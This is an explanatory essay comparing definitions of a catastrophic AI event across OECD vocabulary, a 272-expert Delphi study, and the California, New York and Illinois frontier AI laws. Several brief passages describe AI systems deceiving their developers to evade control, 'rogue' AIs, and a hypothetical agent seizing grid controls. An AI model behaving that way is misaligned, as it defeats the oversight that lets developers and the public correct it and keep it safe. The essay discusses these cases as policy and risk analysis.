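# What Counts as a Catastrophic AI Event

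## What a definition of a catastrophic AI event has to settle

A catastrophic AI event is one that involves an AI system and that someone places in the highest class of severity. Legislators use the phrase, or similar ones, to decide what AI developers must plan for and report. Researchers use it to rank dangers, insurers to work out which losses could hit many policies at once, and company risk managers to decide when an incident needs the board's attention. No single body sets the definition for all of them, and their definitions differ widely.

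Existing thresholds for catastrophe differ widely. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the developers of the largest AI models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale where "catastrophic" begins above one million deaths and 51 deaths would count only as "substantial". Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, counts a cyber event as a catastrophe from $250 million in insured losses, so an event can qualify without any deaths.

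The two death counts differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, and much of that gap comes from the different jobs that regulators and researchers do. A regulator who waited for a million deaths before asking for a report would act far too late. If a researcher put every accident with 51 deaths in the top class, there would be no higher class for a pandemic.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad an outcome would be, likelihood is how probable it is, and risk combines the two. The risk of an explosion at a chemical plant, for example, is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area, where the consequences would be severe. Perset and Aranda (2024) give this example in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

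A definition of catastrophe should be based on how severe an outcome is, not how likely it is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths and a certainty of a thousand deaths both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. If the threshold for catastrophe is a million deaths, only the less likely outcome qualifies.

A forecast of an AI "catastrophe" means little unless the reader knows how much harm counts as one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 70%. Any event that kills a million people also kills at least 50, so the same forecasters could not consistently give a million-death event a higher probability, and they might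 give it a far lower one.

Developers sometimes describe how severe an event could be without saying how probable it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. One of its criteria is whether a framework expresses its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. One framework that scores 0% on this criterion describes a biological threat that could kill millions, but gives no probability for it.

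An event also differs from the risk of an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines an event as an occurrence or a change in circumstances, a consequence as what follows from it, and a catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread harm, such as several million deaths. "Catastrophic" here describes the harm, so a catastrophic risk can be unlikely, and it can exist for years without a catastrophic event. SB 53 makes the same distinction. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk, and uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for the things a developer must report once they occur.

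### The OECD's vocabulary

The OECD has tried to give governments a common set of words for AI failures. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, its experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months. Perset and Aranda, who drafted the result after a survey of over 30 frameworks, standards and laws, start from the question of whether harm has happened, and they recognise four kinds:

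- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

They count a company's financial and reputational losses as harm to property, the last kind. They build five terms from these four harms.

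| Term | Has harm happened? | What the term requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Yes | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the four harms |
| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
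| AI disaster | Yes | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |
| AI hazard | Not yet | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Not yet | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

"Catastrophe" is not one of the five terms. It appears only in an annex, where Perset and Aranda list severity labels from other frameworks, so "disaster" is the nearest equivalent. They adapted that term from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, and they set no threshold for it in deaths, injuries or dollars. Whether a failure qualifies depends on local resources, so the same failure could be a disaster on an island with one clinic and something less in a city with forty hospitals.

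A relative test has much to recommend it because it follows the distress that people actually suffer. But it is hard to apply in the first hours of an emergency, when nobody yet knows what a community can cope with, and "may test" is a weak requirement compared with "exceed". Perset and Aranda also let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means. The vocabulary for potential harm makes even fewer distinctions, so an event that might have killed one person and an event that might have overwhelmed a country are both serious AI hazards.

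The OECD's later work did not add numbers. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a report form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Anyone filing a report must choose a severity, from "hazard" up to "disaster", but may leave out the number of deaths or the amount of money lost. Two countries could therefore both record a "disaster" for events of very different sizes.

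### Five choices

A definition of a catastrophic AI event has to specify which harms qualify, how much harm is enough, who must suffer it, what counts as AI causing it, and whether the harm must actually have occurred. If it leaves any of these open, the person applying it has to decide.

Suppose a government used an AI system to read every citizen's private messages for a year, without causing any deaths, injuries or property damage. Under the OECD's terms this would be an incident, and very probably a serious one, because violations of human rights are among the harms that count. A definition limited to deaths, injuries and property damage, such as California's, would exclude it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that mortality alone cannot measure even existential catastrophe, which it treats as a family of endpoints that need not share a scale. On that view, people could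 survive in large numbers and still lose most of what humanity might have become.

A definition also has to settle how much harm counts and over what period. Suppose an AI system that sets drug doses for a chain of hospitals makes an error one night, and 60 patients die. That is enough deaths for the forecasters' question and for California's SB 53, though SB 53 also has conditions about the kind of model and what the model did. It falls far short of the threshold in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which defines catastrophic risks as those that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, and still allow for eventual recovery. If the 60 patients died one by one over a year, in separate incidents, a definition that counts deaths per incident would never count more than one. Perset and Aranda allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one.

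Many definitions pair a number of deaths with a sum of money, but the ratio between the two varies widely. It is about $20 million per death for SB 53 (which counts serious injuries together with deaths), $100,000 for the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, and $2 billion for the Forecasting Research Institute's question. Nobody proposed these ratios as prices for a life, but they affect which events qualify. If the threshold is $100 billion or a million deaths, an event will probably reach the dollar amount first, but if it is $100 billion or 50 deaths, the event will nearly always reach the number of deaths first.

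Who suffers the harm can matter as much as its size. Verisk designates a catastrophe in the United States only when it expects an event to cause more than $25 million in damage and to affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. If an AI controller overheated a warehouse and the resulting fire destroyed $30 million of stock belonging to one company, the fire would not qualify because it affected too few policyholders, even if the company went bankrupt. A definition also has to settle who can be a victim. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel of experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas of harm on their scale directly included AI systems, and the experts found it difficult to translate the scale to them.

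A definition has to settle what counts as causation, which lawyers will fight over. Suppose an AI system reports that the water behind a dam is at a safe level, the operator has doubts but skips the manual gauge, and the dam overflows. The form that Perset and colleagues designed has options for a direct cause, a contributing factor, a failure to act, overreliance and human error, and a reporter may tick several. Under SB 53, the test is whether the developer's activity with the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, and the law excludes risks from information already publicly available from other sources in much the same form. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with the narrower test in New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Insurers have reason to use a broader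 definition. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written for the insurance modelling company CyberCube, that AI can cause harm while working exactly as designed. They include copyright claims over training data, which don't depend on the system making an error in use.

The last question is whether to count near misses, which are events that could have caused severe harm but did not. For example, an AI agent at an electricity company gains access to the grid's controls, and an engineer disconnects it ten minutes before it would have cut the power. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, and this one would probably be a serious hazard. An insurer may have no claim to pay. SB 53 covers one narrow type of harmless event. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such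 behaviour, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Counting near misses lets people learn from them before any damage occurs, but it requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and careful engineers will disagree about that.

### Five positions

The definitions in use fall roughly into five groups. Researchers who study global and existential risks tend to reserve "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of a civilisation. Legislators prefer a threshold set in law, measured in deaths or dollars, which gives developers, regulators and courts a common standard. Many AI safety researchers, and some developers, care most about loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain, even if few or no people have died so far.

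By a catastrophe, insurers and company risk managers usually mean a loss that a firm or its insurers cannot absorb. They worry especially about correlated losses, in which one cause, such as a fault in a widely used model, harms many parties at once. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses. Human rights bodies and scholars of democracy are more likely to point to slow or widespread harm to rights and institutions, which may build up for years without the catastrophe happening on any single day.

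One text can combine several of these positions. SB 53 sets thresholds in deaths and dollars, but they apply only to certain kinds of incident, including a model evading the control of its developer or user.

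## Catastrophe as harm on the scale of a civilisation

The best argument for reserving "catastrophe" for the very worst outcomes is that they would damage the society that has to learn from them. People make technology safe by learning from its failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, engineers change the part that failed, and later flights are safer. This works because the crash leaves nearly everyone else alive, with working laboratories, courts and factories.

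Recovery also depends on the size of the disaster. After an earthquake, a city gets help from places that were not hit. A disaster that struck every continent in the same month would leave no unharmed country to send doctors, food or money. Hospitals, insurers and finance ministries can cope with heavy losses only while most patients, policyholders and taxpayers are unaffected. An event that overwhelms all these institutions at once requires different preparations from one that kills 50 people, and on this view it should have a separate name.

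COVID-19 spread faster than many institutions could respond. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that the omicron variant had infected a quarter of people in the United States and half of those in Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing. Lockdowns caused a global recession, and the disease still killed millions. Hendrycks and his colleagues fear that AI could help terrorists design a deadlier pathogen, which might spread worldwide before anyone had an effective defence.

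### From global catastrophic risk to AI

This way of thinking is older than today's AI systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named machine intelligence and nanotechnology as sources of unprecedented risks. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Cirkovic brought together 25 experts on dangers including nuclear war, biological weapons, totalitarianism and general artificial intelligence. They put the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review in *Risk Analysis*.

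Writers on AI adopted the idea without agreeing on a number. Hendrycks and colleagues describe catastrophic events as having devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, but give no threshold. They focus more on causes, sorting the risks into malicious use, competitive races that push companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AIs that people cannot control. Their examples often start with harm far below the scale of a civilisation. The chapter on malicious use opens with the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. A similar group might do far more damage with an AI system that could help design weapons.

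*The AI Risk Spectrum* sets its threshold at a tenth of the world's population, counting everyone affected rather than only those killed. One of its historical examples, the 1918 flu pandemic, killed 50 to 100 million people. That was well under a tenth of the people then alive, so the pandemic qualifies only if the count includes people who fell ill or suffered in other ways. Some of the paper's AI examples are hard to reconcile with its threshold. One is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial systems. The United States has only about 4% of the world's population, so an attack on American banks would fall short unless the damage spread abroad.

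### Catastrophic and existential

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and severely limit its potential. Bostrom (2009) treats such risks as an especially severe subset of catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, citing Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, calls a catastrophe existential if humanity never regains its full potential afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same criterion, and count a permanent dystopia as existential as well as extinction.

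A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt over the next two centuries. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make revolt impossible might kill far fewer people and still be existential, because nobody could ever undo it.

Permanence is much harder to observe than death. Ten years into that dictatorship, nobody could be sure it would last forever. Unless everyone has died, calling an event existential is partly a forecast. The category is useful for deciding what to prevent, but it would be little help to an official filling in an incident report.

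Harm on this scale also leaves very little to learn from. According to *Existential Risk*, a later essay in the same tradition, scientific models suggest that natural hazards such as supervolcanoes are extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity within a century. Humanity has no comparable record with the threats it is now creating, so its long survival is weak evidence that it will survive them. Near misses provide some evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine whose captain and political officer had both consented to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that humanity has so far avoided nuclear annihilation through luck rather than wisdom, and they do not want to rely on luck with AI.

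### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to estimate the probabilities of AI catastrophes. In this method, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results.

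The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied a lot between risks. For example, 163 people had expertise in AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 had expertise in environmental harm.

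For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average number of points given to the top level is the panel's estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome.

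Under business as usual, that probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
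| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both categories, so it would be a mistake to add their probabilities.

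Combining all 18 probabilities would also be a mistake, and Saeri and colleagues warn against it. They never asked for the combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. A reckless race between developers, for example, could make several of them more likely at once. If the outcomes were instead independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%.

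With pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The description of this scenario was deliberately brief, so one expert may have pictured strict licensing and another a few voluntary audits. The panel expected mitigation to help, but its ratings don't show which measures would be effective.

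In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. The panel also judged that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to these risks, and that the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, had the most responsibility for addressing them.

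### What the severity scale counts

These results all depend on what the experts understood by "catastrophic". Their scale covered ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Four of these show how the scale works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
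|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
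| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Larger breaches, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

According to MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group that published the full scale online, the experts had to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. An outcome is therefore catastrophic if it meets any one of ten descriptions, so the easiest description to meet sets the minimum for a catastrophe.

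The descriptions differ in severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The infrastructure column gives "multiple countries without power" as an example of a catastrophic outcome but doesn't say for how long. An expert could read that as including an afternoon-long blackout in Spain and Portugal, which is far less severe than a million deaths.

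The money threshold is low too. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, and the world would clearly recover from it. Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of $10 trillion is 100 times higher, while their threshold for deaths is only ten times higher. One of the experts pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

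The question also covered harm from a risk over five years, whether or not it came from a single event. Some experts divided $100 billion by five and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold. One of them wrote that cyberattacks involving AI had already far exceeded it. On that reading, ordinary frauds and hacks could add up to a catastrophe even if no single one was a disaster.

The scale also has a gap. "Severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The scale for property damage has the same gap. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but when Saeri and colleagues tested the scale on six experts, they heard that this was too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the level below it unchanged. They considered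 adding a sixth level but decided it would make the survey harder to complete for little gain in precision.

At least one member of the panel asked which level to choose for losses between the two figures. Someone who expected a $50 billion loss might have rounded up or down, and readers cannot tell which from the published averages. If many rounded up, the published estimate of the chance of catastrophe is too high. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

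The study still has some value, but these problems limit what its percentages mean. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* presented the result as a one-in-five chance of an outcome that might leave millions dead. The 21% also includes outcomes in which nobody dies and the world loses $100 billion, and the study did not collect separate probabilities. On the argument from recovery and learning, many of the outcomes without deaths would not be catastrophes.

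### Objections and replies

Some critics say that civilisation-scale events are too improbable to be worth planning for. An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, compares the case for planning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is meant to make belief in God rational even if God probably doesn't exist. In the same way, a terrible enough outcome can seem to justify any precaution, however unlikely the outcome. The essay also argues that people lack the power to build something that kills everyone and are capable of recovering from their mistakes.

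The usual reply is to multiply probability by harm. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Even the lowest probability implies an expected toll of 80,000 deaths, which would justify a good deal of planning. But that result depends on the 0.01% being accurate. Someone who thinks the probability is a thousand times smaller gets an expected toll of 80, and no historical record exists to settle the disagreement. The comparison with Pascal is strongest at this scale, because the harm is enormous and the probability is close to a guess.

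Planning doesn't have to wait for agreement on the probability, because many precautions would also help against smaller disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and outside audits of developers, all of which could prevent an attack that killed 500 people as well as one that killed 50 million. The IEET essay concedes that losing a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than losing everyone, which is a reason both to worry less about extinction and to have a category for catastrophes that humanity survives.

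Reliance on expert judgement is a more serious problem for the Delphi study. Its panellists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. They rated risks in their own fields and may have been particularly worried about them. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. However, the Metaculus question they cite sets its threshold at 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That death threshold is one-thousandth of theirs, so the agreement only weakly supports their figures.

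Still, nobody has a better source of evidence on events that have never happened, and the Delphi method at least makes experts give reasons and respond to each other's. The objection also applies to the probabilities rather than the definition. A reader can agree that a million deaths would be a catastrophe and still think 21% is far too high. But the objection does weaken the claim in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk management frameworks. That conclusion is only as reliable as the 10% estimate, and it assumes that everything on the top level of the scale is a catastrophe.

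The hardest objection to answer is that a very high threshold makes other disasters look minor. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the threshold for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high". Under that threshold, mass suffering worldwide falls into a lesser category if humanity survives it. The same complaint applies to catastrophic risk. On the scale the Delphi panel used, an AI-designed virus that killed 900,000 people would be "severe" but not catastrophic.

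Defenders can reply that the scale has lower levels, and that a government can act on a "severe" risk without calling it catastrophic. The experts put considerable probability on the middle of the scale, from "substantial" to "severe", although the headline about 18 of the 24 risks leaves that out. The reply works only if somebody is responsible for the lower levels. If a government funded preparation only for events in the top class, its plans would not cover the 900,000 deaths. Some laws therefore set much lower thresholds.

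## Catastrophe as a number of deaths or dollars set in law

When a statute defines a catastrophe by a number of deaths or dollars, both sides of a dispute can check whether an event meets the threshold. Investigators can count the people killed or seriously injured, and accountants can estimate the damage. If California had told AI developers to plan for "disasters that overwhelm society", a company and the state's lawyers could have argued over what that meant.

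SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to determine which companies have duties, and a harm threshold to determine which risks those companies must plan for. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Smaller harms still fall under other laws. Under the text of SB 53 published by AGORA, the law's duties add to existing ones and replace none of them. If a chatbot's bad advice poisons one person, the victim can still sue for negligence, even though the harm falls below SB 53's threshold of 51 people.

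A threshold of "more than 50" deaths can be applied exactly only after an event. Before one, a developer can test whether a model knows how to culture a dangerous bacterium, but cannot distinguish a risk of 45 deaths from a risk of 55. For planning, the threshold works as a rough order of magnitude.

### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" requires a certain kind of risk, a certain amount of harm and a certain kind of conduct by the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the harm and the conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires the harm to arise from the conduct. A model that evades its developer's control without putting many lives or much property at risk doesn't meet the definition.

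SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't define either word or give a probability. Suppose a developer's tests suggest a one-in-10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone release a pathogen that kills thousands. One lawyer could call that risk immaterial because it will probably never happen, and another could call it material because so many people would die. In practice the developer makes the first judgement. The law sets the amount of harm, but each large frontier developer chooses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must publish a framework describing them.

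The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be the only cause. The activities include developing, storing, using and deploying a model, so a risk can qualify even if the company never releases the model. For example, thieves might steal it from a server, or it might do damage while the company's own staff are using it. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same wording in place of its earlier, narrower test.

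SB 53's threshold of "more than 50 people" counts deaths and serious injuries together. Twenty deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, and so would 51 serious injuries with no deaths. The law doesn't define a serious injury, so if a chlorine leak put 60 people in hospital overnight, lawyers could argue about how many of them to count.

SB 53's alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property can be tangible or intangible, which could include software and patents as well as buildings. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If an attack destroyed $600 million of factory equipment and cut the owner's market value by $40 billion, only the $600 million would count, which is below the threshold.

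All this harm has to come from "a single incident", another term the law leaves undefined. A model working without supervision might trick 600,000 people out of $2,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. The campaign would exceed the threshold if it counted as one incident, but not if each fraud counted separately, since $2,000 is far below it.

The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
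- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This list excludes many fatal accidents, such as the hypothetical dosing error that killed 60 hospital patients. The AI system hadn't helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and an honest error is not murder or assault. The accident would probably be excluded even if the hospital used a frontier model. Murder also depends on the killer's state of mind, so a court would have to decide what that means for software.

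The condition about human oversight creates another gap. Suppose a criminal gang directs a frontier model at every step of an attack on a water company, and 200 people die. Prosecutors could charge the gang with murder, but on a plain reading the attack falls outside the second item on the list, because humans supervised the model. SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight counts, so a court might still decide that a gang's supervision isn't "meaningful".

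SB 53 then excludes information that is already public, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution wasn't material. Under the second exclusion, if the US armed forces lawfully used a frontier model to plan an air strike that killed 80 people, those deaths would not count. The third adds little to the main definition, but it makes clear that a developer isn't responsible for another company's faulty program just because its model was running alongside it.

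The law defines catastrophic risk twice. The second definition, in the section that protects employees who report dangers, replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", a wider category with no minimum computing power. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models and still be protected.

### Similar numbers in other laws and bills

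SB 53 followed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 included "mass casualties" in its definition of "critical harm" but did not specify a number of people. Its main dollar threshold was $500 million. SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number and doubled the dollar threshold to $1 billion.

New York lowered the number of people in its threshold. *The RAISE Act* originally barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its entire text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of the California text,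 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the threshold at "more than fifty people". Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

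Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's thresholds closely follow those in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The table compares these texts with an Illinois liability bill and a draft federal proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

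| Text | Status | People killed or seriously injured | Money | What the threshold is used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage | Safety measures, some of them before training |
| SB 53, California | Enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Duties to publish and report |
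| RAISE Act, New York, first version | Replaced in March 2026 | 100 | $1 billion in damages | A ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, New York, final version | In effect from January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Duties to publish and report |
| SB 315, Illinois | In effect from January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Duties to publish and report, with a yearly audit |
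| Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, Illinois | Bill, as introduced | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damage to property rights | A limit on developers' liability |
| AEGIS Act, federal | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damages | A ground for asking a court to halt a model |

The threshold alone is a poor guide to how strict a law is. New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 51, which by itself would bring more risks under the law. But the same rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

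### Duties to publish and report

In the three state laws enacted so far, the threshold determines what developers must write about. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

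None of these laws makes contributing to 51 deaths an offence in itself. California's penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes misleading statements, or doesn't follow its own plan. If a developer met all these requirements and its model still contributed to 51 deaths, it might lose many lawsuits without owing a penalty under SB 53.

The penalties are small as well. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the late changes to the bill. For the smallest company that could count as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

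A fairly low threshold suits this kind of duty because including too many risks mostly just means extra paperwork. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Reports about risks of 51 deaths could help governments with that dilemma.

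The evidence is only as reliable as the companies' own accounts, which is the reason for Illinois' audits. The version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. A company could therefore pass with an honest, well-documented plan that outside experts thought was inadequate.

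### A limit on liability

In April 2026, OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill as introduced, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

Here, crossing the threshold helps the developer. Suppose a carelessly designed model helps terrorists make a nerve agent that kills 99 people and seriously injures nobody else. The families could sue the developer for negligence. If one more person died, the harm would count as "critical", and a developer that had met the conditions would have a defence against all 100 families.

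A broad definition of catastrophe is also better for developers under this bill because it would protect them from more lawsuits, whereas in a reporting law it would add to their duties. SB 53 lists four crimes besides cyberattacks, while the Illinois bill covers any autonomous conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or negligence if a person committed it. A dosing error that harmed 100 patients might qualify if it was bad enough to be criminally negligent in a human doctor.

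Protecting developers in exchange for publishing is hard to defend at this scale. The victims of the worst events would lose a claim that the victims of smaller ones kept, and the developer could earn the protection with documents it wrote itself. Supporters can argue that the protection gives companies a reason to publish, because the bill doesn't penalise a developer for having no safety protocol but would usually leave that developer exposed to ordinary negligence claims.

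A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for it by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for testing.

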